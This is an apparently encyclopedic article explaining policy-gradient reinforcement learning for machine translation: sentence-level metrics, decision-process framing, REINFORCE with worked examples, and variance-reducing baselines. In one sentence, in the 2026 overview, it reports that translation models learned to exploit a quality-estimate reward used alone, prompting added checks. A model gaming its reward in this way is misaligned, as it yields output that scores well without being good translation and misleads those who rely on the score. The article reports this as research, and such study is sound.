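# Reinforcement learning for machine translation: policy gradients with sentence-level rewards

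## Translation models, their usual training and how translations are scored

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another. Since the mid-2010s, most systems have been neural networks that produce a translation piece by piece. Developers have mostly trained them to imitate human translations, adjusting the network's parameters until it predicts each next word well. In reinforcement learning, the model instead translates a sentence itself, and a scoring method gives the complete translation a single number, called the sentence-level reward. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring translations more probable. The model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next word a probability. The algorithm usually updates the parameters using a policy gradient, an estimate of how the expected reward changes with the parameters.

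### The model and its usual training

A translation model gives every possible target sentence $y$ a probability, given the source sentence $x$. No program could store those probabilities in a list, so the model builds them up from left to right:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $T$ for the length of the translation, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a special token marks the end of the sentence. Such a model is autoregressive, because each factor depends on the output so far. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) split "feud" into "fe" and "ud" but kept more common words whole. They found that a vocabulary of 8,000 to 32,000 pieces was enough for good accuracy and speed.

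Two kinds of network fit this description. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors, and the decoder uses them to generate target tokens. A large language model has no separate encoder. It receives a prompt containing the source sentence and a request to translate it, and continues the text. The formula is the same for both. For example, *Mending the Holes* (2026), which trains a prompted language model, starts from the same distribution over target tokens given the source.

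The standard training method is maximum likelihood. For each source sentence the developers have a reference, a translation $y^*$ that is usually the work of a human translator, and they minimise

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y^*_t\mid y^*_{<t},x)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. It is convenient because it is differentiable, gives a training signal at every token, and does not require the model to generate translations during training.

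Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, identified two mismatches between this training and how people use and judge the models. One is that the loss scores single tokens, while evaluation scores whole sentences. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk". At the last word, the loss depends only on the probability of "walk". It is the same whether the remaining probability lies on "stroll" or on "wall", although a reader would accept only "stroll". Wu and colleagues at Google similarly argued that, because incorrect outputs never occur in training, the objective does nothing to make the better of two imperfect translations of a sentence more probable than the worse.

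The other mismatch is exposure bias. In training, the tokens before position $t$ always come from the reference, but in use they come from the model. If the model skips a word and writes "I took a walk", it has to continue from a prefix that wasn't in the training pair, and one error may lead to more. One repair is to mix the model's own words into the training prefixes. Data as Demonstrator does this but still takes its targets from the reference position by position, which Ranzato and colleagues pointed out as a flaw. After "I took a walk", the fifth reference word is "walk", so the method trains the model to write "walk" twice. A score for the finished sentence avoids this problem because it doesn't tie words to fixed positions. How much exposure bias harms a well-trained model is a question for experiments.

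### Scores based on shared words

For most of the period the default score was BLEU, which dates from 2002. It counts n-grams, meaning runs of $n$ consecutive words, that a translation shares with the reference:

$$\text{BLEU}=\left(p_1p_2p_3p_4\right)^{1/4}\cdot\min\left(1,\,e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Each precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with a repeated n-gram counted at most as often as it occurs there. The last factor is the brevity penalty, where $r$ is the reference length and $c$ is the output length. Without it, a system could score well by producing only a few words that are likely to match the reference.

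BLEU is designed to score a whole test set. Neubig and Watanabe (2016) explain in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* that the counts are summed over all sentences before the division. On a single sentence, the formula often gives a score of zero. For example, if the translation is "I took a walk" and the reference is "I took a long walk", all four words match, as do two of the three word pairs and one of the two triples. But the only four-word sequence does not match, so $p_4$ is zero and so is the product. BLEU is therefore a poor reward for single sentences, because a reasonable translation with one missing adjective can get the same score as gibberish.

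One remedy is BLEU+1, which adds one to the numerator and denominator of every precision except the first. The example then scores 0.55. Neubig and Watanabe caution that averaging these sentence scores does not approximate BLEU on the test set very accurately, so a model trained on the smoothed score is optimized for something slightly different from the published BLEU score.

The Google team designed another remedy, GLEU, to use in its reinforcement learning experiments. (An unrelated score for grammar correction has the same name.) GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four tokens and computes precision (matches divided by the n-grams in the output) and recall (matches divided by the n-grams in the reference). The score is the smaller of the two. In the example there are 7 matches, 10 n-grams in the output and 14 in the reference, so precision is 0.7, recall is 0.5 and GLEU is 0.5. Taking the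 minimum penalizes very short outputs, which have low recall, so GLEU needs no separate brevity penalty. It also penalizes padded outputs, which have low precision. Wu and colleagues reported that GLEU correlates quite well with BLEU over a test set.

Both scores compare only surface form. Against the same reference, "I took a long wall" gets a GLEU of 0.71 and "I went for a long stroll" gets 0.22. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) gives this failure on translations that have the same meaning but different wording as a reason to use learned scores as rewards.

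### Learned scores, with and without a reference

A neural metric is a network that predicts the score a human rater would give a translation. Its training data come largely from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers have collected human ratings of system outputs for years. Some of these ratings are direct assessments, which are overall scores from 0 to 100. Others follow MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which professional translators mark each error, and the translation generally loses 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

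MetricX-25 is a learned metric from Google. To build it, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, converted Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, into an encoder and added an output layer that returns a single number. They trained it first on direct assessments and then on a mixture of those and MQM scores. They also added artificial bad examples, such as fluent text unrelated to the source, because ordinary system outputs contain too few of them. Lower scores are better on the MQM scale, so anyone who uses such a score as a reward has to reverse its sign.

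Quality estimation means scoring a translation from the source alone, with no reference. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes metrics with separate versions for scoring with and without a reference, such as COMET-22, which takes the source, the translation and a reference, and CometKiwi, which omits the reference. MetricX-25 handles both cases in one model. A test on WMT's 2024 data measured how often MetricX-25 agreed with human raters on which of two translations was better, or on whether they tied. Leaving out the reference changed agreement only slightly. It fell from 55.5% to 54.8% for English to German and from 57.7% to 56.7% for Japanese to Chinese, and rose marginally for English to Spanish.

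Quality estimation is attractive for reinforcement learning because it allows any text in the source language to serve as training data. What counts as a reference has also become less fixed. For its 2026 evaluation task, WMT (2026) provided references for only some language pairs, and these were machine translations that humans had corrected or that an automatic process had selected and reviewed.

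The agreement figures above are low in absolute terms and are for single segments, the level at which a reward operates. Metrics are much better at ranking whole systems, because errors on individual sentences average out. In the 2025 evaluation, Lavie and colleagues found that large language models used as judges were best at ranking systems, but at segment level three older reference-based scores outranked the trained metrics. One of the three was chrF, which only counts shared runs of characters. The organisers called the result surprising and asked for further analysis. It reverses the pattern of recent years and comes from a test set that they deliberately made hard, so it is not enough to conclude that character counts make better rewards. It does suggest that a metric's high correlation in one year's evaluation is a weak guide to its correlation in the next.

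| Score | Inputs besides the translation | Usable without a reference | Differentiable in its own inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, BLEU+1 | reference | no | no |
| GLEU | reference | no | no |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | no | yes |
| CometKiwi | source | yes | yes |
| MetricX-25 | source, optionally reference | yes | yes |

A neural metric is differentiable with respect to the vectors that represent its input text, but ordinary backpropagation still can't carry its gradient back to the translation model's parameters, because the model produces that text by choosing discrete tokens. A tiny change in the parameters either leaves the chosen tokens the same or swaps one for another, so the score stays constant or jumps. Policy gradients avoid this problem because they need only the value of the score.

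### From probabilities to a translation

A trained model supplies probabilities, and a decoding method uses them to choose a translation. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which may not produce the most probable sentence. Suppose one opening has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.3, while another opening has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses the first opening and gets a sentence with probability 0.18 at best, so it misses the second sentence, which has probability 0.36.

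Beam search reduces such errors by keeping several partial translations at once. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) describe the procedure in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. At each step, the decoder extends each of the $K$ best partial translations with its $K$ most likely next words, then keeps the best $K$ of the resulting $K\times K$ candidates. According to Ranzato and colleagues, this typically added one or two BLEU points in 2015, at $K$ times the computation or more. Plain beam search also favours short outputs, because each added token multiplies the translation's probability by a number below one. The Google team therefore divided each candidate's log-probability by $\left((5+|y|)/6\right)^{\alpha}$, where $|y|$ is its length and $\alpha$ a constant between 0 and 1, and penalised candidates that left source words uncovered. With the model unchanged,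 these two corrections raised BLEU on the English–French development data from 30.3 to 31.4. This gain is as large as many from better training, so a comparison of two training methods means little unless both use the same decoder.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so different runs can give different translations. Reinforcement learning usually relies on sampling because the algorithm can only learn about translations that the model produces. A temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. The model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and the sampler uses probabilities proportional to $e^{z_i/\tau}$. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and raising it to 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. To exclude unlikely tokens, top-k sampling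 keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total.

### From 2003 to 2026

Training for the evaluation score is older than neural translation. Statistical systems of the early 2000s ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of features, such as the probability of each phrase pair and the fluency of the output. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, chose the weights to minimise the measured translation error directly. This error is not differentiable either, but a program can search for the best value of one weight at a time. If only one weight varies, each candidate's total score is a straight line in that weight, and the top-scoring candidate can change only where two lines cross. The program lists the crossings, computes the error in every interval between them,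 and picks the interval with the lowest error. Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, extended the search from short candidate lists to lattices, compact graphs that hold far more candidates. In 2016 Neubig and Watanabe still described the method as the most widely used in the field. Because it searches along one weight at a time, it suits systems with few weights but is impractical for a neural network with millions.

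The neural work began in 2015, when Ranzato and colleagues took a model trained by maximum likelihood and gradually moved it to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, with BLEU as the reward for translation. Two related methods followed within about a year. Minimum risk training minimises expected loss over a small set of sampled translations, and actor-critic training uses a second network to predict future reward. Google tried reinforcement learning at scale in 2016. BLEU rose on English to French but human ratings did not, and the team left the step out of its experiments on production data.

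In 2018, Wu and colleagues applied the method to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and in 2024, Ramos and colleagues replaced BLEU with COMET and its reference-free version. Reinforcement learning returned to translation on a larger scale with language models. After DeepSeek-R1 showed that it could improve reasoning, projects such as MT-R1-Zero applied the same recipe to translation. Many of the newer systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each sampled translation against other samples for the same source sentence. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of translation models from the Chinese company Tencent, describes GRPO with a language model as the judge. The judge scores accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness separately, and these scores are combined into one reward.

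Much of the interest in 2026 has been in training without parallel text. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies GRPO to languages with few translated texts. *Mending the Holes* trains on source sentences alone and adds checks on language and word alignment to the quality estimate, because models had learned to exploit the estimate when it was used alone. The revival also extends beyond language models, as *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) brings the same approach back to encoder-decoder networks.

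## Translation as a decision process and the gradient of expected quality

To apply reinforcement learning to translation, researchers treat the writing of a sentence as a series of actions, one per token, with the sentence-level reward at the end. The mathematics is easier to follow on a small case. Suppose the reference is "the house is small" and the model can produce only three translations:

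| | Translation | Probability | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the house is little | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | the house is small | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| C | a small house | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A means the same as the reference but shares only six of its ten n-grams, and C shares only two single words. The expected reward is the average score weighted by probability, which is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.52. Training should raise this number, ideally by making B more probable.

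### States, actions and rewards

The formal description is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, set out translation in this form:

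- The state is the source sentence together with the tokens so far, $s_t=(x,y_{<t})$.
- The action is the choice of the next token $y_t$ from the vocabulary.
- The transition appends that token, so the next state is always $s_{t+1}=(x,y_{\le t})$.
- The episode ends when the model chooses the end-of-sentence token.
- The reward is zero at every step before the end, and then it is the score $r(y)$ of the complete translation.

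In the example, the state after three actions is the source plus "the house is". Choosing "little" always leads to the source plus "the house is little". The end token then closes the sentence and brings the reward of 0.6.

*MT-RewardTree* (2025), a paper on translation by large language models, uses essentially the same definitions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) instead defined the state as the decoder's hidden vector, which a recurrent network computes from the source and the tokens so far. This choice does not change the gradient, because the source and the prefix determine the vector.

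Most work on translation applies no discount. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later, which keeps the total finite when an episode could go on forever. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) justifies setting $\gamma$ to 1 in language models by the finite length of the output. In translation, a discount would also distort the objective by favouring short outputs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 20-token translation would keep about 83% of its score and a 30-token one about 75%.

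In translation, the current prefix and the chosen word determine the next state, so all the randomness comes from the policy. Robot control is less predictable. An engineer can't predict exactly where a cup will land when a robot arm pushes it, and a learning algorithm has to cope with that uncertainty. Leblond and colleagues call translation a "somewhat trivial" decision process. Because the next state is certain, a program can go back to any prefix and try another continuation. This let them plan ahead with tree search, a technique used in game-playing programs.

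Translation has very large action and state spaces. A game controller offers perhaps a dozen actions, whereas a translation model chooses each token from a vocabulary, which had roughly 37,000 to 40,000 tokens in the 2018 experiments of Wu and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{94}$ different outputs of twenty tokens. *Lagrangian Method for Q-Function Learning (with Applications to Machine Translation)* (2022) bounds the number of states at $2\times 40{,}000^{4096}$, a number with almost 19,000 digits.

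A model with random parameters would almost never sample a sentence with a useful score, so it would have nothing to learn from. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge from a random start in a reasonable time, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, expected every method they tested to fail without pretraining. Maximum likelihood training solves this problem by narrowing the choice of next word. Ranzato and colleagues measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty about the next one. On one of their data sets, perplexity was about 50 for a good language model and about 10,000 for a random one. A pretrained model therefore tries far fewer actions than its vocabulary size suggests.

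### Whole sentences as single actions

Each sequence of tokens produces exactly one sentence, and the reward arrives only at the end, so one can treat the whole sentence as a single action. Translation then becomes a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler repeatedly picks a machine, sees what it pays and tries to earn as much as possible, without learning what the other machines would have paid. In the contextual version, the gambler gets some information before each choice. Here the source sentence is the context and every possible translation is a machine. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) extended this approach from linear models to neural translation.

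The word "bandit" can also describe how much feedback is available. If the developers have a reference translation, they can compute GLEU for as many translations of a sentence as they like. If a reader rates one translation instead, they have a single score and no information about the alternatives. Nguyen and colleagues studied this second situation. In each round, the model receives a source sentence and produces one translation, which a rater scores. The rater doesn't identify the mistakes or provide a correct translation.

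Learning under those conditions can lower translation quality at first, because the model must try out sentences that it does not rank highest. WMT ran a shared task of this kind in 2017, in which a server returned only a score for each submitted translation. Sharaf, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task*, reported that reinforcement learning initially lowered quality by about 3 BLEU points on the development data. Recovering the loss took about 40,000 sentences of feedback, during which users of a live service would have read worse translations. A bug left their results on the test server incomplete.

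The action can be viewed as a single token or as the whole sentence. Both views give the same basic gradient, because the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities. The choice matters when a method uses information about partial translations. A critic, for example, estimates the reward still to come from each prefix, which makes sense only if prefixes are states. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) associates the token view with methods of this sort, and the sentence view with methods such as GRPO, which compute one advantage for the whole output and copy it to every token.

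Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that modelling partial outputs is unnecessary when only complete ones receive a real reward. They compared REINFORCE on whole outputs with a version that treats each token as an action and learns a baseline for each prefix, testing both on summarization and dialogue but not translation. GPT-4 compared each version's outputs with existing answers. On summarization, it preferred the whole-output version's outputs in 70.7% of comparisons and the token version's in 70.4%. On dialogue, the rates were 37.9% and 36.4% with one base model, and 55.3% and 52.3% with another. The differences are small and the baselines also differed, so the results are better evidence that treating the whole output as one action does no harm than that it helps.

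### The gradient of expected reward

For one source sentence $x$, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)$$

where the sum runs over all possible translations. The full objective, which Wu and colleagues at Google also used, adds up this quantity over the training set.

The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the probabilities. The GLEU of "the house is little" is 0.6 whatever the parameters are, and training can change only how often the model writes that sentence. Differentiating therefore gives

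$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This is correct but of little use as it stands, because nobody can compute $10^{94}$ terms. The way out is an identity from elementary calculus. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, and so $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$. Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

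Every term now has the factor $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, so the sum, called the policy gradient, is an average over the model's own translations. We can therefore estimate it from samples.

The derivation never differentiates $r$. In the example, $J=0.6\,p_A+1.0\,p_B+0.2\,p_C$ changes smoothly with the three probabilities, even though GLEU jumps whenever one word replaces another. The score can even come from a person. Nguyen and colleagues had in mind ratings like those Facebook collected, where users gave machine translations one to five stars.

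The identity has to be applied before sampling because a sampled translation's score is a constant with zero derivative, whereas $\log p_\theta$ still depends on the parameters, and ordinary backpropagation can differentiate it.

### The exact gradient in the example

To see what this gradient does, treat the three sentences as the outputs of a softmax. Each has its own adjustable number, or logit, $z_k$, and its probability is $e^{z_k}$ divided by the sum of all three exponentials. The derivative of $\log p_i$ with respect to $z_k$ is $1-p_k$ if $i=k$ and $-p_k$ otherwise. Putting this into the policy gradient gives

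$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k}=p_k\left(r_k-J\right)$$

The push on a sentence is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the current average. For the three candidates:

- A: 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.52) = +0.048
- B: 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.52) = +0.048
- C: 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.52) = −0.096

The gradient is the same size for A and B, even though B is the perfect translation. B's score is six times as far above the average as A's, but B is only one sixth as probable, so the two factors cancel. After a step of size 1, the probability of A rises from 0.600 to 0.625 and that of B from 0.100 to 0.104, while that of C falls from 0.300 to 0.271. The expected reward rises from 0.520 to 0.533, mostly because probability moves from C to A.

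A's logit rises until the expected reward passes A's score of 0.6, and only then begins to fall. This happens even with the exact gradient, so sampling noise is not the cause. It also bears on a dispute over what the training achieves. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued that training initially strengthens tokens that are already likely, even when better ones exist. Later experiments tested this claim.

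### REINFORCE: learning from one sample

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, replaces the average with one or a few samples. In its simplest form, each update has four steps:

1. Take a source sentence $x$.
2. Sample a translation $\hat y$ from the model, token by token.
3. Obtain its score $r(\hat y)$.
4. Change the parameters by $\alpha\,r(\hat y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

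Suppose the sample is A. Its score is 0.6, and the derivatives of $\log p_A$ with respect to the three logits are 1 − 0.6, −0.1 and −0.3. The update is therefore +0.24 for A, −0.06 for B and −0.18 for C. With a step of size 1, the probability of B falls from 0.100 to 0.085. The model has become less likely to produce the best translation, simply because it happened to produce a different one with a positive score. The other possible samples give these updates:

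| Sampled translation | Probability | Change to A's logit | Change to B's logit | Change to C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.24 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.60 | +0.90 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.12 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Weighted average | | +0.048 | +0.048 | −0.096 |

The last row is the exact gradient. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that single updates may be far off but are right on average. Nine samples in ten lower B's logit slightly, and the tenth raises it by a lot. If training stops before B is sampled, its logit will only have fallen.

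Sampling A still raises the expected reward, to 0.544, because C also loses probability. If C is sampled instead, the expected reward falls to about 0.499, because GLEU is never negative and so the update makes even this poor translation more probable. A baseline, which the next section explains, lets the algorithm lower the probability of a bad sample.

### One reward for every token

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the gradient for a sampled sentence splits into one term per token:

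$$r(\hat y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\hat y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\hat y_t\mid \hat y_{<t},x)$$

The same number, $r(\hat y)$, multiplies every term. If the sample is A, "the", "house", "is", "little" and the end token all receive a weight of 0.6, even though the first three words match the reference and only "little" keeps the score below 1. Wu and colleagues described this in 2018 as a source of inefficiency, since a sentence involves tens of decisions but brings a single reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes assigning credit to individual tokens as an open research problem for language models. Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards, is one attempt to solve it.

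The decision process leads to the same result. Each token is credited with the total reward that arrives after it, which without discounting is $r(\hat y)$ at every position. All five tokens get the full 0.6 rather than a fifth of it, because the gradient of expected reward contains no division by length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) examines language model training that does split the reward evenly over the tokens, and argues that this indirectly encourages longer outputs.

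### Comparison with cross-entropy

Let $o_t$ be the vector of raw scores that the network computes for the vocabulary at position $t$, $p_t$ the vector of probabilities after the softmax, and $\mathbf{1}(w)$ a vector with a one at token $w$ and zeros elsewhere. Ranzato and colleagues compared the gradients of the two training losses at this point. Leaving out their baseline, they are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{cross-entropy}}}{\partial o_t}=p_t-\mathbf{1}(y^*_t)\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial L_{\text{REINFORCE}}}{\partial o_t}=r(\hat y)\left(p_t-\mathbf{1}(\hat y_t)\right)$$

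These are gradients of a loss, so training moves in the opposite direction. Cross-entropy moves probability towards the reference token $y^*_t$. REINFORCE instead uses the sampled token $\hat y_t$ as the target, and the score determines how strongly probability moves towards it. Cross-entropy also conditions $p_t$ on the reference prefix, while REINFORCE conditions it on the prefix the model generated.

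In the example, cross-entropy and REINFORCE can push the model in opposite directions. Suppose that A, B and C result from two decisions: the model begins with "the" with probability 0.7 or "a" with probability 0.3, and after "the house is" it chooses "little" with probability 6/7 or "small" with probability 1/7. All other tokens are certain. At the second decision, cross-entropy raises the raw score of "small" by 0.857 and lowers that of "little" by the same amount. REINFORCE with sample A raises "little" and lowers "small" by 0.086 each, a tenth of the size. If the sample is B, which has a reward of 1, the two methods make the same update.

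In practice, a programmer can therefore implement REINFORCE with the code for ordinary training by replacing the reference with the sampled translation and multiplying the loss by the score. *RL in Name Only?* argues that when states are just strings of earlier actions and all tokens share the reward equally, the decision process is degenerate and the method amounts to supervised learning on the model's own filtered outputs. This description of the structure fits translation well. But unlike the references in ordinary training, the "targets" change as the model changes, and with a baseline some of them get a negative weight, which moves the model away from them.

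### What each token earns on average

Equal credit within one sample does not mean equal credit over many. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, started from a different form of the same gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a}Q(\hat y_{<t},a)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(a\mid \hat y_{<t},x)\right]$$

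The inner sum runs over all tokens $a$ in the vocabulary. The value of a token, $Q(\hat y_{<t},a)$, is the expected final score if the model writes $a$ next and samples the rest of the sentence. After "the house is", the value of "little" is 0.6 and that of "small" is 1.0. At the start of the sentence, the value of "the" is 0.657, the average of the scores of A and B weighted by how often each follows, and that of "a" is 0.2. Some methods learn these values directly. *Amortized Noisy Channel Neural Machine Translation* (2021), for instance, applies Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the values and then picks the token with the highest prediction.

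REINFORCE replaces the sum over the vocabulary with the one token that the model sampled and, because it has no table of values, uses the score of the one sampled sentence as that token's value. Of the samples that reach "the house is", six in seven continue with "little", and each lowers the raw score of "small" by 0.086. The seventh continues with "small" and raises its raw score by 0.857. The average is a rise of 0.049, so over many samples the updates correctly favor "small" over "little".

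This also qualifies the result for whole sentences, where A and B had separate logits with equal gradients. In a model that writes token by token, they share the opening "the house is", and the gradient can raise the probability of that opening while also shifting probability from "little" to "small". If each of these two decisions has its own logits, an exact gradient step of size 1 raises B from 0.100 to 0.112 and A from 0.600 to 0.627. B now grows faster in proportion, although A still gains more than twice as much probability. A real network also shares its parameters across prefixes and source sentences, so an update for one sentence can change the probabilities in others, an effect that the three-sentence example leaves out.

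All of these formulas assume that the current model produced the samples. Large training runs often break this assumption by making several updates from one batch of outputs, so that later updates use samples from a slightly older model. The exact correction multiplies each sentence's reward by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A common alternative gives every token the full sentence reward but corrects it only by that token's own ratio. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that this is a first-order approximation, obtained by expanding the product and dropping all terms that multiply two or more small changes. If each of 20 tokens has become 1% more probable, the true ratio is 1.22 and the approximation gives 1.20. At 5% per token the figures are 2.65 and 2.00, so the approximation is accurate only while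 the model stays close to the one that produced the samples.

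## Why the gradient estimate is noisy and how the noise is reduced

REINFORCE is right on average, but a single sample can be far off. Variance measures how far: it is the average squared distance between a single-sample estimate and the exact gradient. In the three-sentence example, the exact gradient for B's logit is +0.048, and the estimates from samples A, B and C are −0.06, +0.90 and −0.02. The variance is therefore

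$$0.6\,(-0.06-0.048)^2+0.1\,(0.90-0.048)^2+0.3\,(-0.02-0.048)^2\approx 0.081$$

Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.28, about six times the gradient itself.

### Where the noise comes from

The estimate is noisy partly because training uses few samples. Averaging $N$ independent samples divides the variance by $N$, so it would take about 35 samples of this sentence to bring the standard deviation down to the size of the gradient. Ranzato and colleagues used one. Using more samples slows training, because the model has to generate each translation token by token and the metric has to score it.

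Long sentences make the estimate noisier. The gradient of a sentence's log-probability is a sum with one term per token. Each term has a mean of zero given the tokens before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. If all tokens contribute equally and the reward hardly varies, a 40-token translation gives an estimate with twice the variance of a 20-token one.

The variance also depends on the level of the rewards. GLEU is never negative, so every sampled translation becomes more probable, and only the relative sizes of the increases distinguish better translations from worse ones. Adding 10 to every score in the example would leave the ranking of the translations and the exact gradient unchanged, but it would raise the variance for B's logit from 0.081 to about 10.8. The MetricX score that *Mending the Holes* uses in its reward runs from −25 to 0, so if used alone and without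 correction, it would make every sampled translation less probable.

### Subtracting a baseline

The standard correction is to subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from the reward. The difference $r(y)-b$ is the advantage. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give a short proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The term that the baseline adds has an average of

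$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so their sum does not change with the parameters. The proof requires only that $b$ does not depend on the sampled translation, so it may depend on the source sentence or the model's parameters. If each token has its own baseline, that baseline may also depend on the tokens before it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), an analysis of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, shows this with the same argument. If the baseline were the sample's own reward, which depends on the translation, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

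With the expected reward of 0.52 as the baseline, the advantages in the example are +0.08 for A, +0.48 for B and −0.32 for C. The update to B's logit is now −0.008 if A is sampled, +0.432 if B is sampled and +0.032 if C is sampled. The mean update is still +0.048, but the variance has fallen to 0.017, so about 7 samples give the same precision as 35 did without a baseline. Sampling the poor translation C now lowers C's logit by 0.224, whereas without a baseline it raised it by 0.14.

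A baseline can also be badly chosen. The table gives the variance for several values:

| Baseline | Variance for B's logit | Sum over all three logits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.081 | 0.179 |
| 0.52, the expected reward | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| 0.6, the score of A | 0.011 | 0.048 |
| 1.0, the best possible score | 0.001 | 0.176 |

A baseline of 1.0 nearly removes the noise for B, because the rare sample of B then has an advantage of zero. But it makes the estimates for A and C so noisy that the total noise is hardly lower than with no baseline. A baseline of 0.502 minimises the total noise, so the expected reward is close to the best choice here. The expected reward has to be estimated, however, and the common baselines do this in different ways.

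### From a running average to the other samples

The estimate that takes the least computation is the average of all rewards so far in training. Ahmadian and colleagues describe it as a strong choice for an estimate with no learned parameters. Its weakness is that it is the same for every source sentence. If the average is 0.5, the algorithm reinforces even the worst translation of a short, easy sentence whose translations all score between 0.7 and 0.9, and it discourages even the best translation of a difficult sentence whose scores fall between 0.1 and 0.3.

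A learned baseline can adapt to the sentence. Ranzato and colleagues trained a linear regressor to predict the final reward from the decoder's hidden state at each position, minimising the squared error. They did not pass this error back into the translation model, to prevent a feedback loop between the model and the regressor. Because the regressor uses only past information, its predictions satisfy the condition in the proof. However, Ranzato and colleagues warned that poor estimates of the average reward can slow convergence.

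In self-critical training, which Rennie and colleagues applied to image captioning, the baseline is the score of the model's own greedy output, so no predictor is needed. Training makes samples that score above this baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. The method requires one extra greedy decoding per input. In the example, the greedy output is A, so the baseline is 0.6, and the six in ten samples that are also A produce no update. Rennie and colleagues also tried a separate baseline for each word, computed by keeping the words sampled so far and completing the caption greedily, but it brought no significant further gain. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, reported better results without extra computation by using a different baseline that Mnih and Rezende proposed in 2016.

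Another option is to sample several translations of the same sentence and use their mean score as the baseline. Wu and colleagues at Google averaged 15 translations per sentence. To stabilise training further, they kept the maximum likelihood objective and added it to the expected reward with a weight of 0.017.

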